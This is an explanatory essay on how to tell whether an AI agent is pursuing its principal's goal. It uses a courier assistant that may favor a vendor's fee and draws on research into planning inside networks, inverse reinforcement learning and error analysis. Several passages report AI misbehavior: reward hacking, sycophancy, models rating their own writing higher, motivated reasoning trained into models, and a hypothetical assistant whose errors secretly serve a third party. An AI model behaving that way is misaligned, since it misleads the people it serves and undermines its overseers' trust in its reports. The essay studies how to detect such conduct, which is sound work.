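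The paper's opening example resembles the depot case. An agent in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one. When the orange star is harder to find, but no farther away, the agent goes to the blue one instead. Its preferences have not changed, so the switch is evidence of how far ahead it can search. The firm could check its existing logs for the same pattern without changing the budget. If the detours occur mainly on mornings when the quicker route is hard to find, limited search explains them better than the fee does. If they are just as common when the quicker route is obvious, the fee is the better explanation.

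Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Mazes.** Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for noisy rationality.
- **Describing colors.** People described one of three colors so that a partner could pick it out. The inferred budgets suggested that stronger players more often reasoned about how the partner would interpret them. Accuracy was about the same as with simpler models.
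- **Chess.** With players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.17% of human moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival that varied how much players relied on first impressions. The inferred budgets grew with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed.

The maze result is the most impressive, but Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same search model they then fitted. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so the method was better at recovering the budgets than the goals. In the chess test, they assumed that everyone wanted to win. That test supports using the method to measure limits when the goal is known, but the courier firm cannot assume it knows the goal.

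A person may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred a single reward and a planning depth that varied from moment to moment. On new episodes of a street-crossing task with 52 participants, their method predicted 64.7% of actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On a driving task with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the better predictions are weak evidence that the new method identified the participants' goals more accurately.

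Flexible limits like these are risky when the agent's loyalty is in question. A model that lets the assistant search deeply near the depot and shallowly everywhere else could fit every detour without including the fee. Kim and colleagues had some outside evidence for their estimated search depths, which correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. The firm would need similar evidence, such as a record of which roads the assistant looked up.

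### What the firm can conclude without identifying the goal

An incorrect model of the search can greatly distort the inferred goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes when a slight error in the model of behavior leads to a large error in the inferred reward. In the courier case, suppose the assistant cares only about time but stopped searching one second before it would have found route A. An observer who assumes that it finished searching will infer that it values the fee at 13 minutes or more, when the true figure is zero.

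A good fit does not show that the noisy-rationality model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. If an assistant takes the depot route on 80% of otherwise identical mornings and the direct route on the rest, the fitted reward for the depot route is 1.39 units higher (log 0.8 − log 0.2). The inferred preference would be the same if a faulty search had led the assistant to the depot 80% of the time.

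If the agent is noisily rational, however, an observer can compare policies without knowing the exact reward. Many rewards fit the behavior equally well, but the paper proves that they all agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. If the environment changed, for example because the bridge closed for good, the candidate rewards could disagree. And when agents discount the future non-exponentially, such as hyperbolically, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that behavior generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

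Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend keeping the whole *feasible set*, every reward that fits the evidence, and choosing the option whose worst result across that set is least bad. One version of the set allows for an agent that falls short of its best by up to a margin *t*.

To apply this to single mornings, suppose the assistant values the fee at *f* minutes. On Monday it takes a depot route that is 13 minutes slower than the fastest route, and on Tuesday it declines one that is 30 minutes slower. If it always chooses the best route by its own standard, *f* is between 13 and 30. If its choice can fall short of that best route by up to *t* minutes, *f* is between 13 − *t* and 30 + *t*.

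| Allowance for poor planning, *t* | Possible value of the fee, *f* | Longest depot detour it could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 13 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8 to 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0 to 45 minutes | 60 minutes |

With an allowance of 5 minutes, the firm can conclude that the fee matters to the assistant. With 15 minutes it cannot, because *f* could be zero, but it still knows that no depot detour will lose more than an hour. The firm can therefore limit its losses before it knows the assistant's motive. If it must choose one value for *f* when *t* is 5, the safest is 21.5, which is wrong by at most 13.5 minutes. Lazzati and Metelli call this kind of worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for a given purpose, and the firm can use it to decide whether to collect more evidence.

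*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over a language model's possible objectives. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and the method identifies unfamiliar prompts for which the result should not be trusted. Narrowing shows that the evidence favors some objectives under the assumed planner, but it does not test whether that planner is correct.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

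The firm may mainly want to know what the assistant will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that maximizes a measured outcome and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The paper examines which decisions an observer can rule out when someone changes that environment.

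Suppose the measured outcome is whether the van arrives on time, and the city is about to close the bridge permanently. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out the town route in favor of the ring road if

P(closed and on time | ring road) + P(closed and late | town route) > 1,

where both probabilities come from past mornings. If the bridge was closed on 80% of those mornings, and on them the ring road was on time 90% of the time and the town route late 90% of the time, the sum is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. The assistant will not choose the town route. If the bridge was closed on only 40% of mornings, the sum is 0.72, and the observer cannot rule out either route. The assistant may believe, for example, that past closures coincided with storms, and that the storms were what made the town route slow.

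Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If the condition fails for every alternative to a decision, some set of beliefs consistent with the agent's past behavior would lead it to make that decision. Observations from several environments can tighten the bounds. If the agent knows that something about the roads will change but not how, its past behavior does not rule out any decision.

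They also relax the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. If the agent notices a difference in value only when it exceeds λ, the sum must exceed 1 + λ. In the example, the observer can still rule out the town route when λ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.5.

A further extension covers an agent that pursues a proxy for the measured outcome. The bounds become wider, and they rule out nothing if the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the outcome. For example, the firm measures punctuality, but the assistant may be pursuing the fee. To use these bounds, the firm would need evidence of how often an on-time route also earned the fee.

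## Examining policies that act without explicit search

Varying an assistant's search time, or inferring it from a log, works only if the assistant searches. The vendor could instead use a powerful routing program to solve millions of delivery rounds in advance, train a neural network to reproduce the answers, and give the firm only the network. Each morning, the network would turn a list of addresses into a route in a few milliseconds, without searching.

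Researchers call this *amortization*, because the developer does the planning computation once, in training, and every later use benefits from it. An *amortized policy* outputs actions directly. When it runs, it may not list options, score them or apply a stopping rule. With such a network, the firm has no search to examine, but it still needs to know whether the network is trying to save time. Unlike a table of routes, the network can handle lists that nobody solved in advance.

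### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. Run one at a time, the 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken about 24 years.

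The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. In fast games against people on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization does not explain the result. The network was still an imperfect copy of Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and the network's rating against other programs was only 2299.

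This network did have a short list of options, the legal moves. A simple program outside it fed in each one and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking at the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network to output a move directly. It solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that scored every legal move. Most of this gap seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position supplied one best move but about 30 move values.

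The networks sometimes failed to finish games they had almost won. In training, every forced checkmate had the same value, 100%, so a mate in three moves looked no better than a mate in five. With no record of its earlier moves, a network could switch from one winning plan to another until it made a mistake. The training labels explain this switching, though someone watching might have thought the network had stopped trying to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

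### Whether trying requires a search

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle. A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that arises within a trained network, and its objective may differ from the training objective. If trying requires this kind of internal search, a game-playing network that outputs moves directly can try to win only if it has learned to search within its own layers.

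This view usefully identifies a specific thing that could be wrong, the represented objective. But it doesn't account well for skilled reflexes. A tennis player has about half a second to return a fast serve, too little time to compare many shots. The player is still trying to win the point, and will change shots if the coach asks for returns down the line.

That example supports a different view, on which an agent is trying to bring about an outcome if its actions would change suitably when the usual means stopped working or the outcome stopped being worth having. Shah has a similar idea, that ascribing a goal to an agent lets us predict its behavior in new circumstances.

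Habits are a useful test of both views. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home may take the usual turn and miss the shop. The search view treats this turn and the tennis shot alike because neither involves a search, although only the shot serves what the person wants at the time. The sensitivity view separates them, because the driver would have made the same turn with or without wanting to visit the shop. It also lets us say that the driver, not the habit, was trying to reach the shop, since the driver turns back on noticing the mistake.

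Psychologists test for habits in much the same way. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. In a later test, the lever delivered no food, so the rats could not learn to stop by pressing it and getting food they now disliked. Moderately trained rats still pressed less, but Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing.

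The final test left out the food because almost any behavior becomes sensitive to outcomes if there is time to relearn it. Similarly, if the vendor retrained the routing network every week, the network's routes would eventually reflect any change in what the firm wanted. The network itself is sensitive to such a change only if its routes shift before anyone retrains it. Otherwise, the vendor and the network have to be judged as one system.

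An agent can also respond to changes in what its actions lead to without responding to changes in what the results are worth. If someone moves a piece so that a winning sacrifice no longer works, a strong chess network will usually play something else. But Ruoss and colleagues' networks have no input that specifies which result is wanted, so a user can't set one to lose. For the version that scores every move, a programmer could change the program that uses those scores so that it plays the lowest-scoring move. The version that outputs moves directly would need retraining. A routing network that receives only addresses and traffic has the same limitation. It may find fast routes in many different conditions, but it could not respond if the firm began to care more about fuel.

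### Look-ahead within a network

Some networks that run without an external search seem to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

Jenner and colleagues mainly used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a slightly different input. If the output changes, the replaced part carried information the network was using. Leela keeps separate information for each square of the board, so they could patch the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the current move and the opponent's reply. In one layer, this reduced the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88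 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal state. It identified the landing square of that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of Leela. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which a search would have to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines, and that it looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

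The network can find the right move through look-ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The same look-ahead signals were present in these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed. The late layers shifted the choice toward safer moves, and 87.3% of the solutions they overrode involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

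In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Leela produces such an estimate only when someone runs it again on the resulting position, so it did not have these estimates when it chose. They therefore don't show that it wasn't trying to win. A preference for safe moves, which usually helps it win, explains its choices better than a wish to lose.

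The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent with no built-in search algorithm or model of the game. It used a recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward from one computing step to the next. Using probes, they could read which way the agent would step onto each square and which way it would push a box off that square. These plans developed over several computing steps, much like a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. Editing the plans changed what the agent did. During training, the agent became able to plan at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

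Of these networks, the Sokoban agent comes closest to being a mesa-optimizer, but reading out its plan does not reveal the objective it uses to choose between plans. Similarly, if the firm found a planned route inside its assistant, it could not tell from the route alone whether the assistant had chosen it for speed or for the fee.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models may plan within the network even though they write one token at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can select a rhyme before it writes the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that compared hunger to a starving rabbit. A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.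 Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in internal state between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had helped prepare for it.

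Two other studies from 2026 found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and suitable words before it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model met this standard in short sentences. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" in preparation for "accountant", and suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, intervening on the model's features switched the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the model wrote during the intervention made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so there was little sign that it had prepared the line for the new rhyme.

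*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined the line break between the two lines in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing the state there had a substantial effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of completions switched to the new sound. The other models had the information at the line break, but their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line.

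This may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues' intervention worked in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, but in only a few when applied at the line break. Changing the last word's representation could change the sound the model has to match. A model that looked back for the sound only when it needed a rhyme would then respond the same way as one that had planned ahead. The test in which models completed a line without its partner is better evidence of preparation, though in the one model Maar and colleagues examined closely, the rhyme mostly influenced words near the end of the line.

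All three 2026 studies used open models. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on them.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its internal map

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioral tests with probes for an agent's beliefs and plans. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which moved through grids one step at a time to reach a goal square. It could see the whole grid and wrote some reasoning before each step, so it was not a purely amortized policy.

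The agent's share of optimal steps fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% with no obstacles to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the agent was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of particular grids.

The agent also handled subgoals well, fetching the key and reaching the goal in every run where a locked door blocked the way. But it still picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door, and 75% of its wrong steps in those runs went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A routing network could likewise favor the depot if the depot lay on many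 of the best routes in its training data.

The probes recovered an imprecise map from the model's internal state. On 11-by-11 grids, the best probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly and generally placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best steps on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong steps would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

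That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. Across grid sizes, the agent's steps matched the best steps on the true grid about 87% of the time, but matched the best steps on the decoded map only 82.5% of the time. If the probe had captured the agent's beliefs exactly and the agent had acted on them, its steps should have matched those on the decoded map more often than those on the true grid. They did so only when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which also makes any step more likely to count as right.

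Reasoning lowered the probes' accuracy at decoding the map from 75% to 60% but raised their accuracy at predicting the next step from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more steps were easier to decode before the reasoning, though a probe recovered the first five steps correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The researchers also patched in internal states from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching any one of three layers never changed the agent's step in 456 attempts, but patching all the layers together always did. When the two grids called for the same step, patching left it unchanged in all 144 runs. The information in these states therefore influenced the agent's actions, but no single layer tested controlled those actions.

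### What competence at many goals implies

Researchers can sometimes recover a model of the world from an agent's choices alone. *General agents contain world models* proves this for its bounded agents, which accept a goal as an input and have a failure rate of at most δ on goals with up to *n* steps. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change. If *P* is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

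√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the courier's bridge is clear on 80% of crossings. The firm asks the assistant to arrange 100 crossings so that either at most *r* or more than *r* are clear, and the assistant's first action shows which goal it picked. A perfect assistant picks "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches when *r* reaches about 80, which reveals the probability. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the formula limits the error to about 0.06.

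In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though the agent failed completely at some goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

The result shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A vast lookup table that made the same choices would contain the same model. The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. It can show that an assistant capable of many delivery tasks must have learned how the roads behave, but the assistant could use that knowledge equally well to save time or to earn the fee. The theorem does not apply to a network that only ever receives one kind of request.

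### Changing the goal and watching the action

A firm can test whether its amortized assistant is pursuing a goal by changing the goal. Suppose the network takes the firm's priority as an input, normally the shortest time. The firm first selects rounds on which saving fuel requires a clearly different route, and confirms that the network can find both fast and fuel-saving routes when given the relevant priority from the start. It then switches the priority to fuel partway through a morning, without retraining. As a control, it rewords the original request without changing its meaning. If the network is pursuing what the firm wants, its routes should change with the new priority but not with the new wording.

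If the firm can access the network's internal state, it can also record that state during a request to save fuel and patch it into a run where the request is for speed. If the patched state represents the goal of saving fuel, the new route should use little fuel, including on rounds that the firm did not use to find the representation. A different route is not enough evidence, since any damage to the network could change the route. Patching between two requests with the same best route should not change the route.

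If the route stays the same, there are several possible reasons.

| Change that had no effect | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A new priority in the request | The network acts from habit, did not register the change, or has another goal | Whether a probe can read the new priority, and whether other requests change the route |
| A new internal representation | The network does not use that information, keeps copies elsewhere, or overrides it later | Patches at other positions and across several layers, and the route favored by each layer |

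Each explanation for a failed patch has occurred in practice. Ma and Rui found rhyme information that most models did not use at the line break, and in Leela, late layers overrode a solution that the network had found. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, 456 failures in a row would normally suggest an effect in fewer than 1% of cases, but patching all the layers worked every time. A null result therefore rules out an effect of the particular change the firm made in that particular place, but does not show that the network has no goal.

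A null result also does not rule out that the vendor chose the training routes with the fee in mind, so the firm would have to examine the training data as well.

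## Telling incompetent errors from misaligned ones

A firm that cannot examine how a vendor trained its assistant can still collect the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is trying to save the firm time but searches badly, its mistakes should help the vendor about as often as they hurt it. If it is working for the vendor, most of them should help. That suggests a working criterion:

An agent's limited computation or knowledge excuses its errors only if those errors do not tend to serve a goal other than the principal's.

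An error that advances another goal is a *self-favoring error*, whether that goal belongs to the agent, its vendor or somebody else.

### Measuring which way errors lean

To apply the criterion, the firm compares each decision with the best one the assistant could have reached. Let *a* be the option the assistant chose, and *a*\* the best option for H among those its own program could have found and evaluated within its budget. K is another party, here the vendor. Then

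loss = U_H(*a*\*) − U_H(*a*), and
gain = U_K(*a*) − U_K(*a*\*).

The loss is never negative, and a decision is an error if its loss is above zero. An error is self-favoring if the gain is also above zero. Honest mistakes will sometimes benefit the vendor by chance, so one self-favoring error is little evidence of misalignment. The errors are biased toward K if self-favoring errors are more common than they would be if K had nothing to gain.

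The firm can calculate the losses from actual driving times without knowing what the assistant believed. An honest assistant may have many false beliefs about the roads, but unless something skews them, they should produce errors in both directions.

### Forty wrong rankings

Suppose the firm gives the assistant 400 pairs of routes to rank by driving time. In each pair, one route uses the depot that earns the vendor its fee, and the other uses a depot that pays nothing. The fee route is faster in half of the pairs. The assistant can time any route correctly, so it is able to rank every pair correctly. It ranks 40 pairs wrongly, and 31 of those errors favor the vendor. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the firm would expect 20 to favor the vendor, and the probability of 31 or more would be about one in 3,000.

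Even odds are the right comparison only because the fee route was faster in half of the pairs. If it had been slower in 300 of the 400, random errors on a tenth of all pairs would produce about 30 errors in the vendor's favor and 10 against, so a count of 31 in its favor would be unremarkable.

The calculation also treats the errors as independent. If one wrong travel time for a road caused 15 of the 31, the firm should count those 15 as one error. That leaves 17 of 26 in the vendor's favor, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The firm must also name the vendor as the suspect before it looks at the results. If it searched 3,000 businesses along the routes, it would expect to find about one with a lean as strong as the original one by chance.

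Even if the assistant favors the fee depot too often for chance to explain, the cause may be an innocent error. For example, the depot might be next to a ring road where the assistant's map shows too little traffic. To find out, the firm can rerun the same 400 comparisons with only the fee removed. The table shows two possible results.

| | With the fee | Fee removed, lean disappears | Fee removed, lean remains |
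|---|---|---|---|
| Errors favoring the vendor | 31 | 20 | 30 |
| Errors against the vendor | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| All errors | 40 | 38 | 39 |

If the lean remains, the fee is not causing it now, and the firm should check the map. If it disappears, the fee was influencing the rankings. The firm could not have seen this from the assistant's accuracy, which is 90% with the fee and 90.5% without it. The fee causes some new errors but also corrects some old ones, in pairs where the fee route was faster.

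Comparing the two runs pair by pair makes the evidence stronger. Suppose the assistant changed its ranking in 22 pairs, and in 21 of them it moved toward the fee depot when the fee was in place. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 21 or more would favor the fee depot about once in 180,000 trials.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Researchers have also tried to classify errors by how consistent they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They used a standard statistical formula,

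error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. They define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error. It is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a route takes 112 minutes. If half of the assistant's estimates are 118 and half are 122, the average is 120, the squared bias is 64 and the variance is 4. Error-incoherence is 4/68, or about 6%. If half are instead 102 and half are 122, the bias is zero and error-incoherence is 100%.

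Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, taking at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. Newer models have since surpassed these. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to repair real software, and answered questions about their attitudes to safety. For the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

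Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models reason longer on harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half still had higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

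Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. With 320 samples per question from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. The courier firm could average an assistant's answers to make a consistent bias easier to see. If the assistant's time estimates have a squared bias of 64 and a variance of 100, averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 10 and leaves the squared bias at 64.

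Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained them to have. They worry more about goals that developers train into a system by mistake.

### Why bias is not the same as misalignment

An aligned assistant can make consistent errors. If every map still shows as open a bridge that closed last week, the assistant will make the same mistake on every run, so its errors will be pure bias. The same is true of a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data.

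Inconsistent errors can also all serve one goal. Suppose that on each run, the assistant recommends the faster route with probability 0.9 and a slower route that earns the vendor a fee with probability 0.1. If the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, the average score is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance, is therefore 90%, although every error earns the vendor a fee. In general, an agent that chooses between two options and errs at random on a share *e* of runs has an error-incoherence of 1 − *e*. The less often the assistant favors the vendor, the more its errors look like accidents by this measure.

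The result is different if the same situations always trigger the errors. If an assistant always took the fee route on the same 10% of questions and never on the others, its error-incoherence would be zero. So the measure can detect an agent that betrays its principal in predictable circumstances, provided the test includes them, but it would miss one that does so at random.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the related objection that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias in what a system tends to do. The small networks in the imitation task consistently missed the target because they could not follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned. The post also points out that a very capable model with tiny errors could have high error-incoherence, which would not be reassuring about its goals. It accuses the paper of stressing the experiments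 in which larger models were less consistent.

One commenter on the post called the main result unsurprising, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes but give no reason to expect more misaligned behavior, so the share of random errors should rise anyway. Comparing long and short answers to the same question partly answers this objection, because it holds the question's difficulty constant. Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal and would fail the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence against such a goal, though this commenter thought the evidence was extremely weak.

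One of the paper's researchers replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to refer to incoherence in errors and to describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. Their finding about longer reasoning holds up better against the criticism than the conclusion they drew from that finding.

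For the courier firm, an error's direction (whom it favors) is separate from its consistency, and only direction correctly distinguishes incompetence from misalignment. The bridge error is consistent but favors nobody, while the fee errors are random but favor the vendor.

### Errors that lean toward the model or its user

Language models often grade other models' work, which lets them favor their own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own writing better than chance and tended to rate it above work that people judged equally good, which looks like a self-favoring error. The preference grew when the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better.

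However, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in the same year that models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to the models, whoever had written it. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so favoring familiar phrasing could produce much of the preference for its own text, even if the model doesn't favor that text for being its own. A suitable control would compare the model's ratings of its own text with its ratings of equally predictable text by someone else.

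*Sycophancy* is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also found that both people and the reward models trained on their judgments sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one. Training can therefore teach errors that tend to win the user's approval but work against the user's interests.

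EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind benchmark in which plausible but wrong advice from the user cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to look out for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

An agent can follow bad advice without being sycophantic, since users often know things that it does not. If a dispatcher wrongly recommends the coast road, the assistant may choose it because it trusts the dispatcher's knowledge of the town. To test this, the firm could give the assistant the same advice in an unsigned note. If the assistant follows the note just as often, it is too trusting in general. If it follows the advice mainly when the dispatcher gives it, it may be seeking approval, or it may have reason to think dispatchers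 know the roads better. The firm could separate these two explanations by telling the assistant that the dispatcher will never see which route it chose.

Some errors tend to raise an agent's score. *Reward hacking* means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested leading agents in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Differences this large suggest that limited ability does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. To attribute a particular shortcut to the score, a tester would still have to check whether the agent took it when no score was available.

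### Motivated reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, provide better evidence by training copies of Llama 3 8B in opposite directions. They used reinforcement learning to reward one copy for recommending risky options and another for recommending safe ones. Other copies learned to prefer immediate rewards, delayed rewards, or compliance with harmful requests. Howe and Carroll then gave each model a list of principles that contradicted its training and asked it to reason through them before answering.

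As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and increasingly wrote *motivated reasoning*, which starts from a desired conclusion and looks for support. In one case, a model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change. Another language model graded the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its grade was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled answers.

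The risky and safe copies started from the same model and answered the same questions, but their errors were biased in opposite directions. A shared misunderstanding could not explain this, so the biases must have come from what training rewarded. Comparing the copies serves the same purpose as removing the fee in the example of the courier's assistant.

The experiment used a small model, and the prompt may have encouraged rationalizing because it asked the risky, safe, immediate and delayed copies which answer they thought was right before they considered the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models directly to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

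An agent can also favor a conclusion by choosing when to stop checking. In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez found that people who saw an unwelcome result on a medical test strip took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. The courier's assistant could have biased its credences in a similar way, by leaving a calculation unfinished whenever the answer so far suited the vendor.

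The direction of the assistant's errors would reveal this habit, even if every check were unbiased. Suppose each check identifies the faster route 70% of the time. The assistant accepts the first result if it favors the fee depot, and otherwise checks once more and accepts the second result. When the fee route is slower, it wrongly chooses that route with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. When the fee route is faster, it wrongly rejects that route with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Over 200 pairs of each kind, it would make about 102 errors in the vendor's favor and 18 against. This imbalance comes entirely from repeating only the unwelcome results.

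### Whether written reasoning reveals intent

The firm might look for the motive in what the assistant writes before it answers. If the assistant writes that a detour will earn the vendor a fee, that is strong evidence that the fee is the motive. If the assistant doesn't mention the fee, its motive is harder to infer.

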